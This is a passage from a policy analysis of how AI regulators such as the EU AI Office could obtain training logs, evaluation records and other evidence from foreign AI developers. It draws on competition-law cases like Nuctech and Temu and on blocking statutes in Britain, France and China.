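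The dispute ended without the JFTC testing its power to punish. BHP dropped its bid on 25 November, eight days after the deadline. In its announcement, BHP Billiton (2008) blamed the economic crisis and the difficulty of getting fair value for the businesses it expected the European Commission to make it sell. When it explained the antitrust position, it did not give the Japanese order as a reason. The JFTC (2008) closed its investigation in December, and it is unclear whether BHP ever supplied the information.

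A state may regard the delivery of a foreign government's order on its soil as an official act that needs its permission. Japan's competition law allows delivery through Japanese consulates, but only if the host country agrees. South Korea and Malaysia both refused to let consular staff serve papers in a case about a television-tube cartel, so the Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) again served them by publication (Martyniszyn 2017, *Japanese Approaches to Extraterritoriality in Competition Law*). The JFTC may also use publication if it has asked a foreign government to serve a document and has received no proof of service after six months.

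Publication satisfies the law of the country that issues the order, so the company can no longer argue there that the order never arrived. Whether the regulator gets any documents depends on what the company stands to lose. BHP had customers in Japan to lose, but a developer that has put its weights online for free and has no office, revenue or staff in the regulator's country could ignore the notice.

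A US federal appeals court faced the same problem in 1980, in *FTC v. Compagnie de Saint-Gobain-Pont-à-Mousson*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sent a subpoena by registered mail to a French manufacturer's headquarters in Paris, and France protested. The court distinguished between mailing a company notice of a lawsuit, which informs it, and mailing an order that threatens punishment, which exercises power on French territory. It held that the FTC's statute had not authorised the agency to serve a subpoena this way. By then, Congress had amended the statute to provide for service of the FTC's demands abroad.

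### Subpoenas and civil investigative demands

American antitrust officials use two main kinds of information order. In a criminal investigation, prosecutors use a grand jury subpoena. In a civil investigation, the Justice Department or the FTC can send a civil investigative demand, which requires documents, written answers or testimony, before deciding whether to sue. The Antitrust Civil Process Act, which governs the Justice Department's demands, expressly lets the department serve them on people and companies outside the United States.

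Unlike the CMA, the American agencies cannot themselves fine a company for ignoring a demand. They have to ask a court to enforce it, and the company can argue that the court lacks personal jurisdiction, or power over it. Constitutional due process allows personal jurisdiction over a foreign company in two situations. A court has power over a company in any matter if the company is "at home" in the United States, which usually means that it is incorporated or has its headquarters there. Otherwise, the company must have deliberately directed its activities at the country, and the case must be connected with those activities.

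In the early 1980s, a New York grand jury was investigating whether the Swiss commodities trading company Marc Rich and its American subsidiary had evaded US taxes. It subpoenaed the Swiss parent's records, and the parent objected that it was a foreign company doing business abroad. In *In re Marc Rich & Co., A.G.* (1983), a federal appeals court held that prosecutors needed to show only a reasonable probability that they would eventually establish the facts on which jurisdiction depended. Proving those facts fully in advance would often require the documents they were asking for. The court upheld a penalty of $50,000 a day until the company complied.

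These rules would probably reach a Chinese developer that sells access to its model to American customers, at least for an investigation into that service. It is less clear whether they would reach a developer that has only published its weights. Thousands of American companies may have downloaded the weights, but the developer could argue that it offered them to the world and directed nothing at the United States in particular. The display makers in the Hsiung case made a similar argument about worldwide sales, but they had sold some panels directly to Americans.

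US courts can also summon individuals. Under section 1783 of Title 28 of the United States Code, a court may order a US national or resident who is in a foreign country to testify or produce a particular document if it finds this necessary in the interest of justice. In civil cases, it must also find that there is no other way to get the document, or to get the testimony in a form it can use. A person who disobeys can be held in contempt and fined up to $100,000, which the court can collect from any property they have in the United States.

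The leading case is *Blackmer v. United States* (1932). Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive, had moved to France and refused to come back to testify in trials arising from the Teapot Dome bribery scandal. A court fined him $30,000 for each of two refusals and had his American property seized as payment. The Supreme Court upheld the fines because a citizen still owes duties to the United States while living abroad.

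Under section 1783, a US court could order an American engineer at a laboratory in London or Beijing to testify. The engineer may remember which safety tests the company ran and when the results came in. But a safety regulator would need a court to issue the order, and the power doesn't extend to the engineer's British or Chinese colleagues. The engineer may also have no right to hand over the employer's logs. Section 1783 is therefore useful for the occasional witness but can't replace an order to the company.

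### Drafting an AI law with this in mind

The CMA needed almost 18 months of litigation to establish that it could order BMW and Volkswagen in Germany to provide information. A sentence in the original Act would have avoided most of this. Martyniszyn argues more broadly that states can narrow the gaps in cross-border competition enforcement by changing their own laws, without negotiating with other states. The same applies to AI safety law, which should state that the regulator may send information orders to developers abroad and that these orders cover records wherever the developer keeps them. The EU AI Act implies that orders can be sent abroad, since it covers providers from any country, but it leaves unclear whether they cover records kept outside the EU.

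The law should also define who must comply with an order. The AI Act puts its duties on the "provider", which it defines as a person, company or other body, while competition law's "undertaking" covers the whole corporate group. If one company in a group trains a model and another signs the contracts with European customers, the second could say that it is not the provider and has no access to the logs, much as BMW's British subsidiary did. The Court of Appeal was able to reject that defence because Parliament had used the word "undertaking", but the AI Office could not rely on that word.

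Service is the easiest of the three problems to solve in advance, because a law can require the developer to appoint someone in the regulator's country to receive orders on its behalf. The EU's authorised representative has this role, so the AI Office should rarely have to serve orders through a consulate or by public notice. This works only if the developer has made the appointment, so a law can also allow a fallback, such as service by email to an address the developer publishes. That would at least prevent a company from avoiding an order by refusing delivery of a letter.

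## Reaching foreign servers through a company's local office

A regulator does not have to send an order abroad if the foreign company has an office in the regulator's own country. Officials can visit the office, ask staff to log in to their work computers, and then copy the relevant files themselves, even if those files are on a server in Shenzhen or Virginia. The officials never leave the country, so the regulator can argue that it has exercised no power on foreign soil. Foreign governments may disagree, because the data still leave their territory.

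This route works only for files the office can reach, and European and American law use different tests to decide which files those are.

### Access and control

The EU test depends on access. The Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR), a 2022 EU law against foreign subsidies that distort competition, gives the Commission inspection powers modelled on antitrust law. Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026) explains that Article 14 lets officials examine business records "irrespective of the medium on which they are stored" and any information accessible to the entity under inspection. The regulation does not define "accessible", which could cover only what an employee can open today or also what the office could get by asking headquarters.

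In American civil cases, Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control", and control can extend to documents that another company holds. American courts disagree about how far it extends. In *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999), a price-fixing case, the federal appeals court for California and other western states defined control as the legal right to obtain a document on demand. Buyers of citric acid had subpoenaed the American firm of the accounting network Coopers & Lybrand for papers held by the network's Swiss firm. The court refused to enforce the subpoena because the American firm had no legal right to the Swiss firm's files. The federal appeals court in New York defines control more broadly. In *Shcherbakovskiy v. Da Capo Al Fine* (2007), it said that access and the practical ability to get the documents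 can be enough.

Suppose an AI developer keeps an evaluation report on a server in San Francisco. A saleswoman at its Dublin subsidiary can open the report because headquarters shared the folder with all staff, but no contract gives the subsidiary a right to it. The report is accessible under the EU test, and a court in New York might well find that the subsidiary controls it. A court in California might not, because headquarters could withdraw access at any time and the subsidiary would have no right to object.

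Suppose headquarters cuts off the subsidiary's access to the folder, but a contract between the two companies entitles the subsidiary to technical documents on request. The subsidiary still has control of the report, even under the stricter American test. But on a narrow reading of the EU test, the report is no longer accessible, because nobody in Dublin can open it.

A company can therefore change the result of the EU test in seconds by editing its file permissions. The American test is harder to manipulate, but it often favours an offshore developer because a subsidiary seldom has a legal right to its parent's files, even though a parent can usually order its subsidiary to hand over documents.

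### The inspections in Warsaw and Rotterdam

The leading European case concerns Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners for airports, ports and borders. The Chinese state ultimately owns its parent, Tongfang. The European Commission suspected that Chinese subsidies were helping Nuctech win European contracts. On 16 April 2024 it ordered an inspection of Tongfang and every company Tongfang controlled, according to the Commission's *Summary notice concerning the initiation of an in-depth investigation in case FS.100068* (2026). From 23 to 26 April, officials searched the offices of Nuctech's subsidiaries in Warsaw and Rotterdam, in the Commission's first unannounced inspections under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR).

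The officials asked for the contents of several employees' mailboxes. The subsidiaries answered that some of these employees were Chinese citizens whose emails were on the parent company's servers in China. The Commission then asked the subsidiaries to place a legal hold on those mailboxes. A legal hold is an instruction to preserve records that may be needed as evidence, including by suspending any routine deletion.

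On 8 May the Commission told the subsidiaries that its requests still stood and that it wanted the data by the time the inspection resumed. It later set that date as 27 May. On 29 May the subsidiaries sued in the General Court of the European Union, asking it to annul the inspection decision and the later requests, including the legal hold, and to suspend them all until it ruled. On 30 May officials resumed the inspection at the Commission's own offices in Brussels.

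Without a legal hold, the emails could disappear long before the judges decided who was entitled to read them. A hold also requires less than a handover, because the data stay where they are. But the subsidiaries could only pass the instruction on to their parent company in China, which had to carry it out.

### Two refusals to suspend the inspection

A company that wants an EU court to suspend a decision must have at least one argument that looks reasonable at first sight. It must also show that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm while waiting for judgment, and that its interests outweigh the public interest in enforcing the decision immediately. Marc van der Woude, the President of the General Court of the European Union, ruled on 12 August 2024 that Nuctech had met none of these conditions.

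Van der Woude found nothing new in inspecting the European premises of a group based abroad, because the Commission had long done so in antitrust cases. He then reasoned from the effects doctrine that if EU law applies to companies abroad, the Commission must also be able to request information from them to check whether they have broken it. Otherwise, companies in Europe would have a reason to store their data elsewhere.

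The Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in the BMW and Volkswagen case. One objection is that the power to regulate conduct abroad does not automatically include the power to compel evidence held there. Nuctech argued that the Commission could not use its investigatory powers in territory outside the EU's jurisdiction, and that the Commission had never tried to do so in an investigation started on its own initiative.

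The rest of the reasoning depended on gaps in Nuctech's evidence. The subsidiaries said they had no access to the emails but did not explain why, and they did not claim that staff were unable to open them from laptops connected to the Chinese servers. They argued that the parent company should answer because the data were in China. They also said that Chinese law prevented them from answering, but van der Woude found that they had not shown how it did so for companies established in Europe. He added that the validity of the Commission's decision depended on EU law.

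When he weighed the interests on each side, van der Woude relied on the fact that the employees used these mailboxes for their daily work in the EU. He wrote that a company may store its data wherever it likes, but cannot use that freedom to refuse the Commission access to information passing through such mailboxes. Otherwise, groups controlled from abroad would have an advantage over European competitors whose servers are in Europe.

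Nuctech appealed, and on 21 March 2025 the Vice-President of the Court of Justice refused to suspend the inspection. Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for Foreign Subsidies* notes that this order dealt only with urgency. Nuctech had not proved that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm, so the judge did not need to consider whether its arguments about foreign servers looked reasonable. No higher court has yet endorsed van der Woude's reasoning on that question.

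In the August order, the President of the General Court decided only that Nuctech had not shown enough to have the inspection suspended, and he said expressly that he was not prejudging the main case. Batchelor, Junck and colleagues nevertheless treated the order as settling the law, writing in *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* that the Court of Justice had held that EU subsidiaries can be required to provide access to data held by their overseas parent.

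The refusals still mattered in practice because suing the Commission does not suspend its decision, so Nuctech had to comply or risk penalties while it waited. Under the FSR, these can reach 1 per cent of annual turnover, plus 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. The Commission resumed the inspection in Brussels again in April 2025, less than two weeks after the second refusal. *Goldwind loses EU court bid to suspend subsidy probe* (Crofts, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the General Court also refused to suspend an FSR investigation into Goldwind, a Chinese wind turbine maker, again because it saw no urgency.

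On 11 December 2025 the Commission opened an in-depth investigation of Nuctech, saying it had sufficient indications that the company had received grants, tax advantages and cheap loans from the Chinese state. It is unclear whether the Commission ever obtained the disputed mailboxes, or whether any of these indications came from them.

### What the General Court still has to decide

An enlarged panel of the General Court heard the main case on 14 April 2026. By then the dispute was about 21 mailboxes. Nuctech's law firm, VBB, says in *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026) that they were archived on the Chinese servers when the company had no reason to expect an investigation. According to the firm, the main legal questions are whether data in such an archive are "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection" and whether the Commission's demands are compatible with international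 law.

The archiving could help Nuctech in two ways. Van der Woude was worried about companies that send data abroad to defeat an investigation, but that concern is weaker if Nuctech archived the emails before it was under suspicion. An archived mailbox may also be harder to open than one in daily use. If the laptops in Warsaw could not open the archive, Nuctech can now give the explanation that was missing in 2024.

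The structure of the FSR gives Nuctech another argument. Article 14 covers inspections within the EU, while Article 15 covers those outside it, which need the cooperation of the country concerned. If Article 14 lets officials in Warsaw demand everything on a server in China, the Commission has little reason to ask China for cooperation. A similar argument helped defeat the Serious Fraud Office in the KBR case.

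The Commission could answer that opening a mailbox from a desk in Warsaw is not an inspection in China. It could also point out that it addressed its decision to the whole Tongfang group, so the "entity subject to the inspection" includes the parent, which can open its own archive. But on that reading, the word "accessible" would hardly limit the Commission's inspections of multinational groups.

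*Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands* (Crofts, 2026) reports that Nuctech's lawyers warned at the hearing against interfering with a company's freedom to organise its own IT systems. The Commission's lawyers replied that companies active in Europe must follow its rules and not hinder investigations into subsidies. The argument about IT freedom seems weak on its own, because nobody is telling Nuctech where to put its servers. It becomes stronger if companies have to give their European offices access to data those offices do not need.

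The judges also asked whether Nuctech could challenge the demands for the mailboxes at all. Van der Woude had noted that the legality of an inspection decision depends on the facts at the time the Commission adopted it, and these demands came later. If the court rules that Nuctech cannot challenge them separately, it could dismiss that part of the case without deciding whether the Commission may demand data held abroad.

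The court had not ruled by mid-June 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons, and it appears not to have ruled by early December either. Meanwhile, China has forbidden anyone to help with the Commission's demands. Simmons & Simmons expect the final ruling to influence how the EU uses similar powers in other fields, possibly including AI law.

### The obstruction charge against Temu

The second unannounced inspection under the FSR also led to a dispute, this time over the company's conduct during the search. From 2 to 5 December 2025, Commission officials searched the Dublin office of WhaleCo, the subsidiary through which the Chinese group PDD Holdings runs the online marketplace Temu in Europe. On 31 July 2026 the Commission sent both companies a statement of grounds, a formal document setting out its objections, accusing them of obstructing the inspection. In Principle's *The FSR in practice*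 reports that this was the first statement of grounds the Commission had issued under the FSR over a company's duty to cooperate.

The European Commission's *Commission sends Statement of Grounds to Temu over possible obstruction of inspection* lists several kinds of information that Temu allegedly failed to provide. Officials had asked who managed Temu's EU business and what IT tools and systems the company used for it, and had requested specific books and records. The Commission described these requests as customary early in an inspection.

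The question about IT systems is especially important for reaching data abroad, because officials cannot ask an employee to open a database they do not know exists. Without a list of the company's systems, they also have little chance of checking a claim that some records are inaccessible. A company that withholds the list may therefore keep more evidence from officials than one that refuses to hand over a particular file. However, the Commission has not said that the missing records were on foreign servers, so the charge does little to show whether the Commission may demand data stored outside the EU.

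Temu (2026) rejected the preliminary findings the next day. It said it had cooperated fully and complied with every request, and it denied receiving any subsidies that distort the EU market. The Commission had apparently not reached a final decision by early December 2026. If it upholds the charge, the maximum fine of 1 per cent of revenue could exceed $500 million, because the whole PDD group's revenue was about $54 billion in 2024.

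### What an AI developer's European office could open

The AI Office has no express power to inspect a provider under the rules on AI models, so it could try to reach foreign servers through a local office only while enforcing the rules on AI systems. For example, it might search an American developer's office in Dublin, where staff sell subscriptions, help business customers and deal with European governments.

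The officials would probably find some evaluation reports, because large customers ask how a model performed in safety tests and the local staff who answer them need the results. Staff who deal with governments may have drafts of the company's replies to regulators, including passages that headquarters later removed. If the office uses the same chat and document systems as headquarters, a search for the model's name might also find messages about a worrying test result. These could show what the company knew before it released the model, including details that a polished report might leave out.

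The data behind the reports would be harder to get. A report might show that a model completed 12 per cent of a set of hacking tasks and link to its full answers, but a salesperson may be unable to open them because only the testing team has permission. Developers often display training logs on web dashboards that employees with the right permissions can open from anywhere, but sales staff are unlikely to have those permissions. The officials might obtain much more of this data if the office also employed a research engineer.

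They would be unlikely to reach the training clusters (the linked computers used to train models) or the weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for its training and can try to remove its safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, recommended keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. A developer that follows this advice would not let its Dublin sales team open the weights. Article 55 of the AI Act gives providers of models with systemic risk another reason to restrict access, because it requires them to protect those models adequately against cyberattacks.

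### Telling security from obstruction

Restricting access to a model can protect it from theft and also keep evidence from investigators. A company may introduce a restriction for security reasons and later find it convenient in an investigation. The regulator therefore has to examine how the restriction works as well as the company's stated reason for it.

The date of the restriction is the easiest thing to check, because access systems usually record when somebody gained or lost permission to open a file. If the Dublin office lost access to a folder of test results a week after the AI Office's first letter, the developer should have to explain why. A restriction imposed two years earlier is much less suspicious, which is why it matters when Nuctech archived its mailboxes. But an early date does not prove an innocent purpose, because a developer could cut off its European offices well in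 advance if it expects to be investigated one day.

The regulator can also compare the access of people who do the same job in different countries. If sales staff in both San Francisco and Europe cannot open the raw test results, the restriction probably depends on what people need for their work. If only the European staff lack access, it looks more like a barrier to investigators. Such a difference can have legitimate reasons, such as export controls or a higher risk of theft at a particular office, but these are more convincing for weights than for a written summary of test results.

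Investigators can also look for exceptions. Suppose headquarters tells an investigator that its Dublin office has no access to detailed test reports, but sends the office one within an hour whenever a large customer asks. Security concerns can't easily explain the difference, because the report was safe enough to send to a customer. The Dublin office's emails and support tickets might show how often this happened.

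To make these comparisons, the regulator needs the developer's access policy, its permission lists and the history of changes to both. The developer may keep these records abroad too, but the August 2024 order suggests that a company claiming to have no access has to substantiate the claim. An honest developer could do this quite easily by producing the records. Handing them over carries a much smaller security risk because they don't contain the weights or the test results, but permission lists would still be useful to a thief, so the regulator would have to protect them.

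If the restriction is genuine, the regulator should write to the developer itself and ask for a supervised session on the machines that already hold the weights, rather than insist that the developer weaken the restriction by giving the local office access. The regulator can reasonably expect the developer to send copies of test reports and the messages about them, since these are less valuable to a thief than the weights.

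## Laws that forbid handing evidence to a foreign authority

A developer that agrees to send its test reports to a foreign regulator may break the law at home. Many countries have a blocking statute, which forbids people or companies from giving evidence to a foreign authority, or complying with a foreign measure, without their own government's permission. Most of the early ones were reactions to American competition enforcement. Ontario passed one in 1947 after a US grand jury demanded the records of Canadian paper companies. Britain followed in 1964, when American shipping regulators wanted documents from British shipowners.

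### The uranium cartel

In 1972 uranium producers from Canada, France, Australia, South Africa and Britain began to fix prices and share out customers. Several of their governments encouraged them, partly because the United States had closed its market to foreign uranium, which left the producers with too few buyers. The price rose from about $6 a pound that year to more than $40 in 1976, though the oil crisis also contributed.

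Westinghouse, an American maker of nuclear reactors, had promised electricity companies tens of millions of pounds of uranium at fixed prices without buying it first. In 1975 it announced that it would not deliver, and the companies sued. Westinghouse blamed the cartel for the rise in uranium prices. To prove this, it needed papers and witnesses from the British mining company Rio Tinto-Zinc, so a federal court in Virginia sent the High Court in London a letter rogatory asking for them.

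The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to order the company to hand over evidence in *Rio Tinto Zinc v Westinghouse* (decided December 1977, reported 1978). It held that the company could withhold documents sought under a different antitrust law if they might expose it to fines under European competition law, because English law protects companies as well as people from incriminating themselves.

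The witnesses had also refused to incriminate themselves. The US Justice Department, which was running its own grand jury investigation of the cartel, then obtained an order that gave them immunity and required them to testify. The Law Lords thought this changed the nature of the request, because English courts could help with a civil trial in Virginia, but the testimony would now also serve a criminal investigation into what British companies had done outside the United States. The British government told the court that it considered the investigation an infringement of UK sovereignty. Lord Wilberforce remarked that, in antitrust, one state's policy may be to defend what another state's policy is to attack.

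In 1976, instead of leaving the matter to their judges, Canada banned the release of documents about the uranium talks and Australia gave its Attorney-General the power to forbid the production of evidence for foreign courts. The Justice Department's investigation ended in 1978 with a single misdemeanour charge against the American company Gulf Oil, which paid a $40,000 fine. The missing evidence probably contributed to this modest result, but the involvement of friendly governments also made the case awkward to prosecute.

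### The British Act of 1980

Under the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which is still in force, a British minister can forbid companies doing business in the UK to comply with a foreign measure that regulates international trade and threatens British trading interests. Section 2 lets a minister prohibit a person in the UK from producing commercial documents for a foreign court or authority if the documents are outside that country and the demand infringes UK jurisdiction or harms UK sovereignty, security or foreign relations. Ministers can also block demands made before any proceedings have started, which is when investigators usually send them. The penalty for disobedience is an unlimited fine.

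The Act also limits what American plaintiffs can collect. It bars British courts from enforcing foreign judgments for multiple damages, and it lets a British defendant that has paid triple damages abroad sue in the UK to recover the part that exceeds the plaintiff's actual loss.

Ministers have seldom used these powers. In 1982 they ordered British companies to ignore American restrictions on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. In 1983 they forbade British airlines to provide evidence for American antitrust proceedings over the collapse of the low-cost airline Laker Airways. However, the Act would suit an AI case quite well, because it defines "document" to include any device that stores material, which is broad enough to cover a server holding the weights of a model built in London.

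### The French ban

France passed its law in 1968, also in response to American investigations of shipping, and widened it in 1980. Article 1 forbids French residents and companies to give foreign public authorities economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information that could harm France's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. Article 1 bis, added in 1980, forbids anyone to request, look for or hand over these kinds of information as evidence for foreign judicial or administrative proceedings, whether or not disclosure could cause such harm, unless a treaty provides otherwise.

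On paper, this ban is very broad. It would cover a Paris developer that sent its evaluation records to South Korea's science ministry for an investigation under the AI Basic Act. The penalty is up to six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, or €90,000 for a company.

But French prosecutors have hardly ever used the law. The only well-known conviction is from 2007, when France's highest criminal court upheld a €10,000 fine on a French lawyer. He had tried to trick a former insurance director into giving him information for an American lawsuit over the insurer Executive Life. He was gathering evidence for the other side, so his conviction is weak evidence that a company risks punishment for answering a demand addressed to it. A French company facing a large American fine could reasonably decide that the French law was the smaller risk.

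In 2019 a report by the politician Raphaël Gauvain recommended much heavier penalties, but the government changed the procedure instead. Since April 2022 a company that receives a foreign demand has had to report it to SISSE, the economic security office in the finance ministry, which has a month to advise whether the ban applies. The company can then show the foreign authority an official letter about the specific documents, which is more persuasive than citing a rarely enforced statute. The French government also learns which foreign authorities are asking for what.

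### Chinese rules on data and secrets

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise. Under Article 36, Chinese authorities handle requests from foreign judicial and law enforcement bodies according to treaties or reciprocity. Organisations and individuals in China may not give these bodies data stored in China unless the competent Chinese authorities approve. A company that breaks this rule faces a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan (roughly $14,000 to $140,000). If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan and the company can lose its business licence.

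Article 36 does not define a law enforcement body. A developer could argue that the AI Office is only a regulator, but the Office can impose fines, so few would want to test this argument on a Chinese ministry. The article also sets no deadline for approval. China Daily reports that Nuctech cited the Data Security Law, among other rules, when it refused to give the European Commission access to emails in China.

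Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, applies the same approval rule to personal information stored in China. The fines can be much larger, up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover for serious breaches.

China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers scientific and technological secrets as well as military and diplomatic ones. Government bodies decide what is secret through a formal procedure, and nobody may send secret material abroad without approval. Under the Criminal Law, a person who supplies state secrets to a foreign organisation normally faces five to ten years in prison, and life in the worst cases. Even a company that could absorb a fine would find it hard to ask an engineer to risk prison to answer a foreign regulator's request.

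### Decree 835

In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued Decree 835, a set of 20 articles on countering what it regards as improper foreign jurisdiction. Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the decree took effect on publication. The decree targets a particular foreign measure, such as one investigation, whereas the Data Security Law protects a category of information.

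Article 6 puts the Ministry of Justice, together with other agencies, in charge of identifying improper measures. Any person or organisation may suggest a measure. The ministry must consider whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection with the conduct, and whether the measure harms China's interests or the rights of its citizens and organisations. It may also consider any other relevant factor, which gives it broad discretion. It may then announce its finding.

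*Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (Xinhua, 2026, in Chinese and English) forbids any organisation or individual to implement an improper measure or help implement it. Zheng, Ying and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read the ban as starting when the ministry makes its announcement. But the ban's wording does not mention an announcement, so a cautious company might worry about a measure that the ministry has not yet named.

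Chinese citizens and organisations may apply for an exemption if special circumstances mean they really need to comply. They must explain the facts, their reasons and how far they need to comply. The ministry can then allow compliance within a specified scope.

Under Article 12, officials can inspect the premises of anyone they suspect of complying with an improper measure and copy documents there. Article 13 lets the ministry issue a prohibition order against a particular company or person. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering*, explain that a company is exposed to administrative penalties only after it receives this order. Until then, officials can summon the company for a talk and tell it to correct its conduct. A company that disobeys a prohibition order faces fines and, under Article 17, restrictions on public contracts, trade, travel and sending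 data abroad. For an AI developer, a ban on sending data abroad could do more harm than any fine, because it could cut the developer off from its foreign users.

Article 14 lets Chinese citizens and organisations sue anyone who has harmed them by complying with an improper measure, and ask a Chinese court to stop the conduct and award damages. If a developer gave the AI Office files that included test results from a Chinese cloud company, and the Office then acted against the cloud company too, the cloud company could sue the developer in China. A similar right to sue already existed under China's sanctions law, and Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) cites a case in Nanjing that ended in a settlement of 99.7 million yuan (about $14 million).

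Article 8 lets China put foreigners who promote or take part in an improper measure on a "malicious entity list", refuse them visas, freeze their assets in China and forbid Chinese companies to deal with them. Zhao and Zhu expect the list to include mainly politicians, think tanks, scholars and advisers rather than businesses. Those groups could include the outside experts whom the AI Office may appoint to test models, since many of them work at universities and research institutes.

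In the decree, China also claims the power to regulate conduct abroad that has an appropriate connection with China. China therefore objects to how far other states take this power, rather than to the power itself. Under Article 4, if China and another state both claim jurisdiction over the same conduct, they may settle the matter through treaties, diplomacy or talks between their authorities.

### The order of 15 May 2026

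The decree's text appeared on 13 April 2026, the day before the General Court heard Nuctech's case against the Commission. The Ministry of Justice first used the decree on 15 May, in its Announcement No. 5, which Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026) gives in English. The ministry, together with the Ministry of Commerce and other authorities, had determined that the EU's cross-border investigation of Chinese entities in the Nuctech case was improper. The announcement barred any organisation or individual from carrying out the investigation or assisting with it, with immediate effect.

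A spokesperson said the EU had arbitrarily demanded broad and unnecessary information located in China. The Ministry of Commerce also accused the EU of compelling Chinese banks to cooperate and asking them for information unrelated to the case. It repeated its January 2025 finding that the EU's foreign subsidy investigations were a barrier to trade and investment. Both ministries threatened further measures if the EU continued.

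The announcement does not identify the information that companies must withhold. Squire Patton Boggs' *China's first prohibition order targets the EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation* (2026) points out that it also does not specify whom it binds and has no territorial limit. Read literally, it binds a Polish technician in Warsaw who copies a mailbox for the Commission. The law firm thinks the real targets are the third parties whose help the Commission needs, since the Commission itself is unlikely to back down. These could include banks, lawyers and IT contractors with business in China. The order probably puts less pressure on Nuctech, because the Chinese state controls its parent company and could have told Nuctech to refuse without the order.

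Lawyers disagree about whether the announcement is a prohibition order, which affects the penalties. Squire Patton Boggs calls it one. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* (2026) treats it as a finding under Article 6 and says that the ministry had not publicly issued any prohibition order under Article 13. The announcement cites Articles 3 and 6, which supports CMS's reading. A bank that helped the Commission after 15 May would therefore face a talk with officials and possible lawsuits, but the ministry would have to issue a separate order before imposing the heavier penalties.

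Nuctech can use the order in litigation. In 2024 the company failed to show how Chinese law prevented its European subsidiaries from answering, but it can now produce a government document forbidding cooperation with this investigation. However, the order may have little bearing on whether the Commission's demands were lawful when it made them, because that was two years before the order existed.

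### The second order and its result

On 19 August 2026 the ministry made a second finding, about JD.com, a Chinese online retailer that wanted to buy the German electronics chain Ceconomy. The Commission had been investigating the deal since May. In Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into e-commerce giant JD.com unlawful* (2026), a spokesperson again accused the EU of demanding broad and unnecessary information and threatened countermeasures. CMS notes that this announcement, like the one in May, does not specify which requests are unlawful. CMS thinks the ministry was trying to limit the flow of information from China rather than stop the investigation.

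The Commission completed the case despite the order. On 3 November it approved the takeover with conditions that will last ten years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU clears JD.com's takeover of German chain, flags subsidies as market risk* (2026). It found that JD.com had received cheap financing, tax incentives and grants from China. It is unclear whether JD.com had already supplied enough evidence or obtained an exemption, or whether the Commission relied on other sources.

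JD.com had a strong reason to satisfy the Commission because it could not complete the purchase without approval. The AI Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, so the AI Office has less leverage. A Chinese developer under investigation would be closer to Nuctech's position, with a European business to protect but no need for the regulator's approval.

China is likely to use such rules more often. Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026) reports that in September a vice minister of justice announced plans to expand the country's "legal toolkit" for foreign affairs over the next five years. Both findings so far concern foreign subsidies, but the complaint about broad demands for information located in China would apply equally to a request for training logs.

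### How the bans work

The British, French and Chinese laws differ most in what sets off the ban and whom a company can ask for permission.

| Type of ban | Examples | What triggers it | The company's way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | French law of 1968, Article 1 bis | A foreign authority wants evidence | Ask SISSE whether the ban applies, or use a treaty |
| Unless approved | China's Data Security Law, Article 36; Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41; state secrets law | Someone wants to hand over protected information | Apply for approval, remove the protected parts or, for data and personal information, use a copy held abroad |
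| On a named measure | UK Act of 1980; Decree 835 | The government objects to a particular foreign measure or demand | Ask that government for permission |

A company can often work around a ban that applies automatically or requires approval. Article 36 covers data stored in China, so a developer that trained its model in a rented data centre in Malaysia could produce the logs from there. Article 41 covers personal information, so the developer could delete the names. Under the French law, a developer could ask the foreign authority to send its request through a treaty channel, if one exists. In each case, the home government may not have considered the investigation and may not object to it.

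Those methods are much less useful once a government has named the investigation. Deleting names does not help, because the ban covers assistance with the investigation whatever the documents contain. Using a copy held abroad may not help if the ban has no territorial limit. The company cannot claim that it misunderstood the law, and it can hardly hand over evidence unnoticed when its government is watching the case. It can apply for an exemption, but it would be asking officials to permit what they have just publicly condemned. CMS found no published example of an exemption under Decree 835.

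A ban on a named measure usually begins only when the government acts, which is an advantage for regulators. An AI regulator that requests the most important records early, in a narrowly worded letter, may receive them before a ministry gets involved. A narrow request would also be harder to criticize as broad and unnecessary.

### Model artefacts held in China

Training logs stored in China are clearly data under Article 36, so a Chinese developer would need approval to send them to the AI Office. The logs contain little personal information beyond the engineers' names, but secrecy could be a bigger problem. A log can show how many chips a company has, what type they are and how well they work together, which the Chinese government may not want foreigners to know. If the regulator only wants to check the total computation, the developer could offer a shorter record without hardware details.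 The developer would still need approval, but the authorities would have less reason to refuse.

Evaluation records also fall under Article 36, and they are more likely to contain personal information because developers sometimes build tests from real conversations with users. Developers can usually remove this information, though doing so takes work. The most sensitive records are the model's full answers to questions about weapons or hacking. The authorities could classify an answer as a state secret if the test revealed a weakness in a Chinese power network or if a government laboratory had helped run it. A regulator might then receive the scores without the answers it needs to check them.

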